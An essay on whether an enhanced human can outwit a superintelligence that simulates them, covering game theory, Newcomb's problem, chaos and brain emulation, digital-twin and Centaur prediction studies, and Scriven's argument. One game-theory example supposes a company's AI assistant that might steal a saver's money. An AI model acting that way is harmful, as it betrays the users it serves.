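# Whether an enhanced human can outwit a superintelligence that simulates them

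## The contest and what would count as winning it

A superintelligence that holds a model of a person's mind can run it to predict what the person will do. Any plan the person thinks of will also appear in the model, so the superintelligence can prepare for it. The question is whether the person can still win, and whether having a better mind than people now have would help. The situation is hypothetical, but its parts are familiar. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has dealt since the 1920s with opponents who try to predict each other. Philosophers have argued since 1969 about how to act when someone has already predicted your choice.

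The person is the human being who is simulated. Their mind may be ordinary or enhanced ("transhuman"), meaning that technology has raised their memory, speed or reasoning beyond the ordinary human range. The predictor is the superintelligence, a machine intellect far above the best human minds, which runs the simulation and acts on what it learns. The size of the gap between them matters. *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide*, a catalogue of the games such machines might play with people, assumes that the gap would be like that between an adult and a child, an expert and a novice, or a human and an animal. These gaps are very different, because a novice knows the rules of the game they are losing, while an animal may not know that there is a game. Enhancement would presumably move the person closer to the novice's position.

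A *detailed* simulation is one fine enough to reproduce the person's reasoning and choices when it receives the same inputs. The predictor may not have those inputs. Its copy lacks anything the person has acquired since the scan, and a faithful model of one mind doesn't include a model of the weather or of everyone the person will meet. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that chaotic systems, where tiny initial differences grow into large ones, destroy information that no intelligence can recover. A detailed simulation can therefore still be wrong, so it makes sense to treat the predictor's accuracy as a number that could be high or low.

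### Four meanings of "outwit"

A person can manage one kind of victory over a predictor and fail at the others.

The enhanced human might win by making one prediction fail, for example by drinking coffee when the predictor forecasts tea. This looks easy for someone who knows the forecast. A comment in the online discussion *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* argues that deciding to act differently is what makes the forecast wrong, wherever it came from. But the choice of drink need not affect anything important.

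An enhanced human might get a better result than an unpredictable stranger would in their place, even without surprising anyone. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game between a human and an agent that can simulate the human fully. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers sum to 10 or less, each receives what they wrote, and otherwise both receive nothing. If the human is certain to write 9, the agent can predict this and does best by writing 1. A stranger whose number the agent could not predict would not have this influence over its choice.

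The person might refuse to give in to threats. Carrying out a threat has drawbacks for whoever makes it, and the threat helps them only if the target gives in, so a predictor that foresees a refusal has less reason to threaten. Here too, the person benefits from being predicted correctly.

Or the enhanced human might overpower the predictor by disabling it or taking what it controls. This is usually what winning means in stories about humans and machines. It depends on weapons, allies and access at least as much as on thinking.

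### The two-door game

A small game shows the contest at its barest. The person must leave a building by one of two doors. The predictor can guard only one. It runs its simulation and posts the guard, and the person then chooses a door without seeing where the guard stands. The person wins by taking the other door. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the person's payoff written first, the possibilities are these:

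| | Predictor guards left | Predictor guards right |
|---|---|---|
| Person leaves by the left door | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Person leaves by the right door | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

The payoffs in each cell add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum. Whatever one player gains, the other loses, which leaves them nothing to bargain over.

Let *a* be the probability that the predictor correctly forecasts which door the person takes. The predictor guards the door it forecasts, so the person escapes exactly when the forecast is wrong, which has probability 1 − *a*. Escaping pays 1 and being caught pays −1, so the person's average payoff is 1 − 2*a*. They have a 1 percent chance of escaping a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time, and no chance of escaping a perfect one. The person's intelligence can help only by lowering *a*.

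Lowering *a* also helps only up to a point. A predictor that was right only 30 percent of the time, and knew it, would guard the door it did *not* forecast and catch the person 70 percent of the time. Against an opponent that tracks its own record, the person can count on at most an even chance. Beating a perfect predictor would therefore mean raising the person's chance of not being caught from zero to one half.

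One way for the person to escape half the time is to choose a door at random. A pure strategy is a single action, such as leaving by the left door. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) defines a mixed strategy as a probability distribution over pure strategies, such as going left with probability *p* and right with probability 1 − *p*. Suppose the predictor knows *p* but can't predict the draw. It guards the likelier door, so the person's chance of escape is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is largest when *p* is one half. If the predictor also picks its door with equal chances, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The two strategies are then best responses to each other, which makes them a Nash equilibrium, the only one in the two-door game. With any pair of definite doors, one player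 could do better by switching.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern analyzed a lopsided version of the game in their 1944 book, which founded game theory, as Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* recounts. Holmes is on a train to Dover, pursued by Professor Moriarty, and either man can get off early at Canterbury. If both choose the same stop, Holmes dies, for a payoff of −100. If he reaches Dover alone, he can flee to the Continent, for a payoff of 50. If he gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on, he is alive but still in England, for a payoff of 0. If Holmes goes to Dover with probability *p*, his average payoff is −100*p* when Moriarty goes to Dover and 150*p* − 100 when Moriarty stops at Canterbury. The two are equal at *p* = 0.4, where Holmes averages −40 whatever Moriarty does. If Holmes flipped a fair coin instead, Moriarty could hold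 him to an average of −50 by always going to Dover. Moriarty's own best strategy is to go to Dover with probability 0.6, and when both men play their best strategies, Holmes dies with probability 0.48.

This Moriarty can reason as well as Holmes but cannot look inside him. If he had a simulation that showed where Holmes would actually get off, the 40 and 60 percent probabilities would be useless.

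The last idea from game theory is commitment, which means fixing a choice in advance so as not to revise it later. Game theorists study it with a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and makes the best reply. Simulation puts the person in the leader's role whether they want it or not. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can pay to learn the other's action before choosing their own. It proves that if a subsidy makes the cost of simulating negative, the simulator always simulates, and the game becomes one in which the other player leads with a definite action. Leading is bad for the person in the two-door game, because if they commit to the left door, they will find the guard there. In some other games leading is an advantage, and a player can even use commitment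 against an opponent.

The two-door game closely resembles a problem philosophers call Death in Damascus. A traveller in Damascus runs into Death, who has an appointment to meet them in whichever city Death has predicted they will be, Damascus or Aleppo. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) explains that once the traveller leans towards fleeing to Aleppo, that leaning is evidence that Death will be there, which makes staying look better again. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) considers a Death who predicts perfectly. It criticises a traveller who meets Death in Aleppo and reasons that they could have survived by staying in Damascus, because by the traveller's own beliefs Death would have been in Damascus too.

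### Newcomb's problem

The standard case of a person facing a predictor is Newcomb's problem, which involves no guard or pursuit. Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a person may take either an opaque box alone or both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted that they would take both.

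| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Person takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Person takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two respectable rules of choice disagree here. The first, which philosophers call dominance, favors taking both boxes because the lower row in each column is better by $1,000, whatever the predictor did. The second weighs each outcome by how likely it is given the choice. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, calculate that with a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time, one box is worth $900,000 on average and both boxes are worth $101,000. With accuracy *a*, one box is worth 1,000,000*a* dollars on average and both are worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*a*, so one box is worth more when *a* is above 50.05 percent.

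Causal decision theorists, who judge a choice by what it brings about, take both boxes because nothing the person does now can change what is in them. Their opponents take one box because people who do so end up with more money. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* sides with the opponents. Its predictor is Omega, a superintelligence from another galaxy that has been right on all 100 occasions so far, and Omega has since become the usual name for an almost infallible predictor. Both camps agree that someone who hears of the game early enough to bind themselves to one box before Omega examines them should do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a causal decision theorist can consistently think it rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but irrational to act on it when the time comes.

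The table also shows how little a person can gain by outwitting Omega. Someone who tricks Omega by seeming likely to take one box and then taking both gets $1,001,000, which is 0.1% more than the $1,000,000 for someone Omega correctly predicts will take one box. Someone who makes the prediction fail in the other direction, by taking one box after Omega predicted two, gets nothing.

### The intuition that the stronger mind wins

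The two-door game consists of one hidden move, so a stronger mind can gain an advantage only by raising *a*. Most people's first reaction, though, is that the person has no chance. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, explains why with a chess example, in which people weaker than the chess program Stockfish can predict that it will win but not which moves it will make. This reasoning suits contests that resemble chess, where the whole position is in view and a small advantage on each of forty moves adds up, but it does not carry over to a single hidden move.

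Orion's Arm, a far-future fictional universe written by many contributors, has turned the intuition into a rule for its writers. It sorts minds into levels and asks contributors not to show a lower-level mind deliberately fighting a higher-level one and winning. It says that a mind two or more levels up can "effortlessly model" the one below. It allows rare exceptions, which would take an alliance of a great many weaker factions, mistakes by the stronger mind, some event around the stronger mind that it failed to understand or foresee, or near-equality between the two. Even then, the victors can hardly ever be sure that they won, because the stronger mind may have wanted the fight, or a third and higher one may have used them as a tool.

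These are house rules for fiction, not evidence about real minds, and they make it true by definition that nobody out-thinks a mind one level up on its own terms. The exceptions are still well chosen. They mostly concern overpowering, and they work through numbers or through the stronger side's errors and ignorance. Only near-equality depends on how good the weaker mind is, and it is the only exception that enhancement could bring closer.

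### What decides a contest

The outcomes of the games above depend on what the predictor knows, who can still change their move, and whether the two sides' interests are wholly opposed, rather than on the gap in intelligence that intuitively seems decisive.

In their 2024 paper, Kovařík and colleagues imagine a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors by consulting a random number generator. With mixed-strategy simulation, the opponent learns only that each action has probability one third, which gives it no advantage. With pure-strategy simulation, the opponent learns which action the robot will take and wins every round. A predictor might have either kind of knowledge about a person, or know them only as they were when scanned.

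The outcome depends partly on who can still change their move. If the person can see the guard before choosing, they walk out of the other door, however good the simulation was. If the predictor can move the guard after the person has reached for a handle, it needs no simulation. In Newcomb's problem, the person is still free to choose after Omega has left, but the million dollars is already either in the box or not, and the person could only have influenced that before the scan.

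Who benefits from simulation depends partly on whether the human's and the superintelligence's interests are wholly opposed. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that in zero-sum games the ability to simulate benefits only the simulator. In other games, it can help or harm either player. In one of their examples, a saver, Alice, is afraid to hand her money to a company's AI assistant, which might steal it. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant first, there is an equilibrium in which she ends up $16,250 better off on average than if she had walked away, and the company $25,000 better off. In another of their games, only the simulated player gains. In a third, where the two can cooperate only as long as the simulated player keeps some privacy, both lose.

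## What a detailed simulation can tell its owner

The predictor's accuracy *a* determines the outcome of the two-door game, and a simulation can bring *a* close to 1 only if it meets four conditions. It must reproduce the person's structure, meaning the wiring of their brain and the rules by which its parts affect one another. It must start from the person's state at the scan, including their memories and feelings. It must then receive every later input that affects the choice. Finally, it must finish with enough time left to move the guard before the person acts.

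A simulation can send the guard to the wrong door if it misses part of how the person decides, what they remember or what they hear, or if it runs too slowly. Suppose an enhanced human has an implant that settles close decisions, and the predictor has guessed how the implant works instead of copying it. The simulation reproduces the person's fears and habits faithfully but can still be wrong about which option the implant will pick. A scan that reads the wiring correctly may miss a faint memory that the left door sticks. If someone behind the left door coughs after the scan, the person hears it and goes right, while the copy hears nothing and goes left. If the machine needs ten minutes to reproduce five minutes of thought, the person will have left before the prediction is ready.

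Something missing from the simulation, even something as small as a cough, can help the person outwit the predictor if their choice depends on it. Let *q* be the probability that a missing factor decides the choice. Suppose the forecast is no better than a coin toss when that happens and is always right when it doesn't. The predictor's accuracy is then (1 − *q*) + *q*/2, or 1 − *q*/2, so the person outwits it with probability *q*/2. If a missing factor decides one choice in ten, the person succeeds one time in twenty. To have an even chance, they need *q* = 1, which means that a missing factor must decide every choice.

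The predictor can try to narrow these gaps too, by watching the person after the scan and feeding what it sees and hears into the running copy, provided the copy keeps up with the person. The scan itself is a harder problem, because no instrument measures anything exactly.

### Measurement errors that grow

In a chaotic system, uncertainty grows exponentially. If the scan has an error of *d*, the error after a time *t* is about *d* × e^(*t*/*T*), where *T* is the system's Lyapunov time, the time in which an error grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. A prediction stays useful until the error reaches some size *D* that matters, at *t* = *T* × ln(*D*/*d*). Because this time depends on the logarithm of the scan's precision, a scan a million times more precise extends the forecast by only about 14 Lyapunov times.

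Weather is the usual example of a limit on prediction. AI Impacts estimated that after about 10 days, atmospheric simulations do worse than a guess based on the location's past weather. Better instruments extend such a limit a little, but heat and quantum effects leave some uncertainty at the scale of atoms that no intelligence can remove.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to brains. Single neurons, small networks of neurons and networks in sense organs can all behave chaotically in some conditions but not others. When they do, the Lyapunov time is typically under a second. The paper concludes that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows will stop matching the original within about a second. The formula allows a little longer for a very precise scan. If the Lyapunov time is half a second, a millionfold gain in precision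 adds another seven seconds, which still doesn't help to predict what someone will do on Friday from a scan made on Monday.

Past that horizon, the predictor can still estimate probabilities. It can run the simulation a hundred times from slightly different starting states. If the copy goes left in 80 of the runs, the predictor guards the left door and expects to be right 80 percent of the time. The pure-strategy simulation has then become a mixed-strategy one. This can also fail, because the statistics of some chaotic systems drift unpredictably, and others settle into one of several quite different patterns depending on how they start. AI Impacts leaves open whether brains behave in either of these ways.

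People are predictable, often for years at a time. AI Impacts concedes that its argument from chaos can seem to prove too much, and that the parts of the brain behind a given behavior may not be chaotic, or may be chaotic with steady statistics. Someone who is terrified of dogs will avoid the door with barking behind it, whatever their individual molecules are doing. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked over a thousand Americans the same questions about their attitudes and behavior twice, two weeks apart. The questions had 3.7 possible answers on average, and people repeated their own answer 81 percent of the time. Two weeks is more than a million seconds, so those answers must depend on features of the mind that neural chaos doesn't change.

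A person choosing between two similar doors has no standing reason to prefer either one, so their stable features may cancel out and leave a passing fluctuation to decide. Chaos therefore protects the person from prediction best when they are close to indifferent between the options, and offers little protection when they are deciding whether to betray a friend. Even with similar doors, habit can decide instead, and people who try to act randomly tend to leave patterns.

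Several readers of AI Impacts' essay on omniscience also objected that controlling a chaotic system doesn't require predicting it far ahead. An expert pinball player keeps the ball in the parts of the table where the flippers can still direct it. Likewise, the predictor could pump smoke under the right-hand door, and nearly everyone would go left regardless of the fine detail of their brain. But this control lapses when the interventions stop. One reader suggested that if a machine has to keep correcting for chaos, a retreat into nature would be enough to clear a person's mind of its influence. The same reader noted that an agent is very hard to steer if it bases its decisions on randomness that the other side can't affect.

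### States that no scan can copy

Quantum mechanics may prevent the predictor from overcoming chaos with a finer scan. The no-cloning theorem rules out perfectly copying an unknown quantum state, and measuring such a state generally disturbs it and reveals only part of it. If a person's choices depend on states like these, the predictor can't read them all without changing the person.

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) asks whether human brains depend on quantum details in a way that limits outside prediction. He regards the question as scientific, important and unsolved. Either answer is consistent with all known physics and biology.

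Aaronson's proposal requires *Knightian* unpredictability, a term from economics for uncertainty to which nobody can reliably attach probabilities. Radioactive decay doesn't qualify. Nobody can say when an atom will decay, but physicists know the probabilities exactly, and Aaronson counts anything like that as mechanistic. Ideally, he says, the definition should exclude even the weather, since forecasters can arguably give well-calibrated odds for it. He looks for such uncertainty in the initial conditions of the universe, because the laws of physics describe how a state develops but don't specify the state everything started in. A "freebit" is a quantum state that goes back to those beginnings, that nobody has measured, and for which nobody has a justified probability. If freebits reach the brain and the brain amplifies them into actions, then a person contains facts about their future behavior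 that no predictor could have collected in advance.

Alan Turing described an early version of this idea at 19, in a letter to the mother of a dead friend. He wrote that the will might determine the action of atoms in a small part of the brain, and that the rest of the body might amplify it.

Aaronson says his freebit picture would be wrong if outsiders could predict human brains, in terms of probabilities, as well as they can predict a digital computer with a random-number generator attached. The probabilities would have to be accurate, but the machine wouldn't have to name the door each time. If it assigned a 70 percent chance to "left" on many occasions, the person would have to go left on about 70 percent of them. The machine would also have to obey the laws of physics and leave the person intact, and Aaronson admits that "intact" is hard to define. For example, it is unclear whether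 a predictor that first replaced every neuron with a microchip that seems to do the same job would have scanned the person or destroyed them. He remains skeptical of his own picture, and claims only that it is coherent and that experiments could count against it.

In the two-door game, freebits would keep the predictor from exploiting a leaning towards one door, but they can't raise the person's chance of escape above one half. The person needs only a fair physical random device to do just as well, and its odds can be public.

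### How far brain emulation has come

To copy a brain directly, rather than infer its habits from outside, a predictor would need whole brain emulation, a running model of the brain in fine physical detail. Progress has been slow even in the simplest cases. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have known all the connections between them since 1986. According to AI Impacts, nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the worm as of 2023, partly because of a lack of funding. The wiring diagram also gives only part of the nervous system's structure and nothing about its state.

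Estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain differ so widely that they mainly show how little is known. If modeling neurons and synapses is enough, the estimates run from 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second. Modeling proteins and the fine branches of each cell would take about 10^21, and following the random motion of molecules would take 10^43. In an informal poll of neuroscientists, most thought the requirement was likely between 10^18 and 10^25. The disagreement is about whether details in the brain average out below some scale, so that a simulation can ignore anything smaller. If chaos amplifies tiny differences until they change behavior, there is no such scale, at least for the choices it affects.

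Aaronson distinguishes simulating a particular brain from simulating something brain-like that could pass for human in conversation, though both are called emulation. An emulation could have all of a person's memories and opinions, convince their family, and still go left when the person goes right. It would be a very successful copy of a mind, but it wouldn't help its owner much in deciding where to post a guard.

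Enhancement could make the first kind of success easier. AI Impacts observes that the things people design tend not to be chaotic, because designers want them to behave predictably. If an enhanced human's extra memory and reasoning ran on digital chips, a scan could copy the exact states of those chips without error. Such a person could be far cleverer than an ordinary human and also easier to simulate, unless their engineers had included a good source of randomness.

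### A duel with a brain reader

Researchers have set people against a machine that predicts their movements from their brain signals. About a second before a voluntary movement, a slow electrical change called the readiness potential begins to build up over the motor areas of the brain. Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues tested whether people can still cancel a movement after this buildup has begun by having them duel the machine (*The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, 2015). The same laboratory's review, *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, gives the details.

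Ten people took part, each with a button on the floor and a light on a screen. They won a point for pressing the button while the light was green and lost one for pressing it after the computer had turned the light red. In the first stage, the computer turned the light red at random times while scalp electrodes recorded brain activity before each press. The researchers trained a classifier on those recordings. In the next two stages, the classifier analyzed the signals live and turned the light red when it detected a coming movement.

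People managed to press under a green light in roughly two-thirds of trials when the stop signals were random, but in only about one-third when the classifier triggered them. In about 20 percent of trials they pressed after the light had changed, and in another 15 percent they started to move but stopped. In the remaining trials the light changed and they didn't visibly move, which could mean a false alarm or a very early change of mind. Some of these trials showed a second brain signal that accompanies movement preparation, so at least some were real cancellations.

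People could cancel the movement if the red light came more than about 200 milliseconds before their muscles became active. After that point they could not avoid starting to move, though they could sometimes still stop before pressing the button. In the trials that the computer won outright, the red light usually came after the leg had started moving, so the computer was detecting an action as much as forecasting one.

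This falls far short of predicting which door someone will take. The review *Free Will and Neuroscience* points out that the classifier learned only whether and when people would move, not what they would do, since there was only one button. *Predict or classify* warns that similar experiments that look backward from a press to the brain activity before it leave out movements that people prepared and then dropped, which makes the brain signals look more decisive than they are.

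The person can't easily hide the signal, however. In *Suppress Me if You Can*, researchers showed participants the size of their readiness potential after every movement and asked them to find a way of moving that kept it small. They found no evidence that anyone could do this on purpose. A predictor with electrodes on the person's head would therefore know about a second ahead that some movement was coming, but the person could still change their mind for most of that second.

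### Models of particular people

A predictor that can't read the brain can still learn from what people say. In this research, a *digital twin* is a language model that is given a large amount of information about one person and answers questions as that person would. In a 2024 study, Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and views. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to imitate the person. The models matched 69 percent of people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. People matched their own answers 81 percent of the time when asked again two weeks later, so the researchers reported a normalized accuracy of 85 percent.

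That figure became well known, and it is easy to misread. If 70 percent of people leave a building by the right-hand door, a model that predicts "right" for everybody will be correct 70 percent of the time without any information about individuals. To find out whether a twin captures anything specific to its person, we have to compare its accuracy with that of a model that has no information about that person.

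In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other topics. They then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, putting identical questions to the same people and their twins. They scored accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the answer scale. The twins scored 0.748. Models given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and political party, scored 0.746, and a model given nothing about the person scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629, so even poor predictions can score fairly high on this measure.

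The twins did somewhat better at ranking people, such as by how much they liked an idea. Across participants, the correlation between twin and human answers averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 with demographic facts alone. The twins therefore accounted for about 4 percent (0.20 squared) of the differences between people. Their estimates of a group's average answer were limited too. Peng and colleagues calculate that these were about as good as asking ten humans.

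The revised Park study uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reports more favorable results for the twins. It combines the participants' interviews with their survey answers, excluding answers to questions that duplicate the one being predicted.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers that match the person's | Average error in games for money (scale 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with demographic facts | 61% | 0.27 |
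| Model with the interview | 69% | 0.28 |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 73% | 0.29 |
| The person, two weeks apart | 80% | 0.21 |

On the survey, the model with the most information agreed with the person 73 percent of the time and with a generic model that knew nothing about them 64 percent of the time. The model with demographic facts agreed with the person 61 percent of the time and with the generic model 75 percent. This suggests that the model with the most information picked up something specific to the individual. Some of this is simple retrieval, because the interviews state the answer to about one question in ten and give grounds for inferring it in about another four in ten. The benefit of extra detail also diminishes quickly. When the researchers discarded 80 percent of each interview, the interview-only model's accuracy fell by just over two percentage points.

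The games are closer to the contest with the predictor, because participants made choices with real money at stake, such as how much to share with a stranger or whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Personal information gave little or no help in predicting these choices. Assuming that everyone makes the average choice gives an error of 0.28. The models with interviews did not beat that, and the model with demographic facts beat it by only 0.01. All the models overestimated how much people would maximize their own earnings, and richer information about the individual did not correct this.

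Across five social science experiments on whole groups, the models were good at predicting which effects would be larger, with a correlation of 0.92, but the typical effect they predicted was about five times too large. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for personality questionnaires. Models with a low average error often just stayed close to the answers people usually give, and only GPT-4 convincingly did more than that, on some traits.

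These results don't limit how accurately a superintelligence with a brain scan could predict someone. Even the 80 percent rate at which people repeat their own answers isn't a limit, since a copy of someone's present state might reveal which answers they were about to change. The results do show that a model can look accurate by predicting what people in general would do, and that a two-hour interview helps much less than most of us would expect in predicting one person's next choice when something is at stake.

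### Predicting the next move

Laboratory experiments are better than surveys for testing whether a machine can foresee what someone does next, because they record long runs of decisions rather than opinions. In *Centaur* (published in a journal as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*), Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) collected data from 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 people made over 10 million choices, and trained an open language model on it. They left a tenth of the participants out of the training data, then had the model predict each of those people's choices from their earlier ones.

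The score for such a test is the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the person's actual choice. Lower scores are better, and Centaur scored 0.44, against 0.56 for psychologists' specialized models. Since e^(−0.44) is about 0.64, Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for the older models. Random guessing between two options would give 50 percent. On a set of logical reasoning problems, a kind of task missing from its training, Centaur's figure was 19 percent. So even the best general model of human choice, though clearly better than its predecessors, would leave someone in the two-door game a good chance of getting out.

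*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can forecast someone's next choice from their previous real choices and still fail to generate a whole sequence of human-like choices. This weakness matters a great deal for a predictor. In the paper's example, a person chooses repeatedly between two options, one of which pays off more often until the odds suddenly reverse. A model that always repeats the person's last choice will be right on most trials, missing mainly the moment when they switch. When the model has only its own earlier choices to repeat, it never switches, even after the odds reverse.

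When Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur in this way on such a task, it switched only weakly after the reversal, and in some runs it never left the losing option. They also report that, unlike people, it did not explore more when it had more turns left to benefit. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur explored much as people do on the same kind of task, so the two teams disagree about at least this case. On a card-sorting test outside its training, Centaur did worse than a specialized model at both tasks.

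A predictor that watches the person continuously can correct its model after every move, so it needs only the first skill. One that scanned the person last week and has seen nothing since must base each new prediction on the choices its copy has already made, so an early mistake becomes part of the history it uses for all later predictions.

Other critics object that Centaur predicts behavior without explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it proposes no mechanism of thought, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) finds no explicit mechanism for planning ahead behind its human-like results on a planning task. This is a serious complaint for psychology, but a guard who needs to know which door someone will choose doesn't need to know why. Even psychologists can get some use out of a model they can't explain. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed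 theories of choice from experiments on synthetic participants supplied by Centaur, and the study reports that such theories can hold for real people. Those theories predict what share of people will pick each option, so their success is in predicting groups.

The missing mechanism would start to matter to the predictor if the person were enhanced. Centaur learned from the choices of ordinary people, so it may have little relevant data for predicting someone who remembers every previous round and can compute the odds exactly. A predictor facing such a person would have to understand how their mind works, or copy it.

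## Whether a known prediction can be defied

Even if the predictor solves these problems and copies the person as well as possible, the person may be able to learn the prediction and do something else. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, used this kind of contrariness to argue that some human choices are unpredictable in principle. Philosophers still disagree about how much his argument proves.

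### Scriven's proof

The proof concerns "contrapredictive" people, who care more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option they get. They would rather take their worst option unpredicted than their best option as predicted. If coffee is worth 5 to someone and tea is worth 3, surprising the predictor must be worth more than 2. Everyone in the two-door game is contrapredictive, because only surprising the predictor counts there.

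Scriven needs three premises:

1. The person is able to take any of the options, and chooses rationally among them.
2. The person is contrapredictive towards this predictor.
3. The person knows what information the predictor has, and can work out what it implies about their own choice before they have to make it.

Suppose the predictor's information implies that the person will leave by the left door. By premise 3, the person can draw the same conclusion. By premise 2 they want to falsify it, and by premise 1 they can, so they leave by the right door. The conclusion was false, so some of the information behind it must have been false too. Accurate information therefore can't imply any definite forecast, and the predictor can only guess.

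Scriven's result is surprising because nobody has to tell the person the prediction. Forecasters have always known that announcing a forecast can spoil it, and they usually avoid this by keeping it secret. Secrecy doesn't help in Scriven's case, because the person could retrace the reasoning behind any forecast and then act against it, so no forecast would be correct.

Working out the prediction would also be better than choosing at random. A random choice among *n* options matches the forecast one time in *n*, while a person who knows the forecast never matches it. With two doors, knowing the forecast raises the chance of escape from one half to one. But this advantage lasts only while the predictor makes a definite forecast. Once it realizes that the person can retrace its reasoning, it can toss a coin to place the guard, and the chance of escape returns to one half. Scriven accepts something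 close to this, since his predictor can then only guess.

An onlooker can sometimes predict a defiant person's choice when the predictor can't. If a friend of the person knows that the predictor has forecast "left", the friend can safely forecast "right". Scriven answers that the person could defy the friend instead if they knew what the friend knew. But he admits that nobody can falsify every forecast when each option has been forecast by someone, as happens when two forecasters disagree about which of two doors a person will choose.

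Scriven proposes a test for anyone who doubts premise 1 because they think a person whose behavior we fully understood would *have* to do what we predicted. Someone guesses aloud whether a listener will turn his head left or right, and the listener turns it the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching the one an omniscient psychologist would have made. After ten rounds, the chance that no guess matched the psychologist's is 1 in 1,024, so the listener has almost certainly defied at least one prediction the psychologist would have made. This is convincing for predictions that the listener hears, but it doesn't show that he could work out for himself what the psychologist had concluded, which premise 3 requires.

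### Who finishes calculating

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson argue that Scriven's proof depends on a hidden assumption. They grant that the predictor and the person both have perfect knowledge and calculate without error, but they question whether both can finish calculating. The predictor has to work out what the person will do, which depends on how much the person calculates about the predictor. The person has to work out what the predictor will conclude, which depends on how much the predictor calculates about the person. Scriven assumes that some pair of computing budgets would let both finish. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and find no reason to believe it.

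A simple model shows how an attempt to defy a prediction can fail. Suppose each side can predict the other only by simulating all of the other's steps, and then needs at least one more step to act on the result. If the predictor has a budget of *p* steps and the person has *h*, the predictor finishes only if *p* is greater than *h*, and the person finishes only if *h* is greater than *p*, so they can't both finish. If the predictor finishes, its forecast is correct and the person never learns it. If the person finishes, the predictor has to guess.

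So for any person there could be a predictor with enough computing power to foresee their choice, and for any predictor there could be a person with enough to defy it. Scriven wanted something stronger, a single person whom no possible predictor could foresee. A person might achieve this by refusing to choose until they have finished calculating, however long that takes. But if the predictor were equally patient, neither would ever stop calculating, and the person in the two-door game would never leave the building.

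This puts the person at a disadvantage, because a superintelligence has more computing power almost by definition. Enhancement would increase *h*, but a moderate increase achieves nothing under this model. The person would have to out-calculate the superintelligence and also know everything it knows about them. Scriven suggests that the person could hire their own observers, who might supply some of the data but not the computing power.

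### Defiance as a program

Scriven's argument fits into a three-line program:

```
def person():
    forecast = predictor(person)
    return "right" if forecast == "left" else "left"
```

The second line runs the predictor on the person's own program, and the third reverses the answer, so the predictor is wrong whichever door it predicts.

The predictor may never produce a prediction. If it works by running the person's program, and that program runs the predictor, each keeps starting the other and neither reaches an answer. Suppose instead that the predictor stops after a million steps and outputs "left" by default. A person who can run two million steps can run the predictor until it outputs "left" and then go right. A predictor with three million steps can correctly predict "right" by running this person's program to the end, because that program calls only the million-step predictor.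 To defy the new predictor, the person would need a new program and more than three million steps.

The trick therefore works only if the person can run the predictor. Someone who lacks its code, its data or the time to run it can't execute the second line and has to choose in some other way, which a powerful enough predictor can simulate.

Alan Turing used the same reversal to show that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Dorst gives the proof in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*. Suppose a program could solve the halting problem. We could then write a second program that runs the first to predict whether the second will stop, then loops forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stops if the prediction is that it won't. The first program's prediction about the second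 would always be wrong, so no program can solve the halting problem.

Turing's result allows unlimited running time, but a guard has to be in place before the person leaves. The time hierarchy theorem, a basic result about computation, covers programs with deadlines. It shows that a program given sufficiently more time can answer some yes-or-no questions that no program can answer within the original limit. The proof constructs a program that runs each faster program on that program's own text and gives the opposite answer. This slower program has its own time limit, so anything with a still larger limit can run it to get its answer. Lewis and Richardson described the same escalation.

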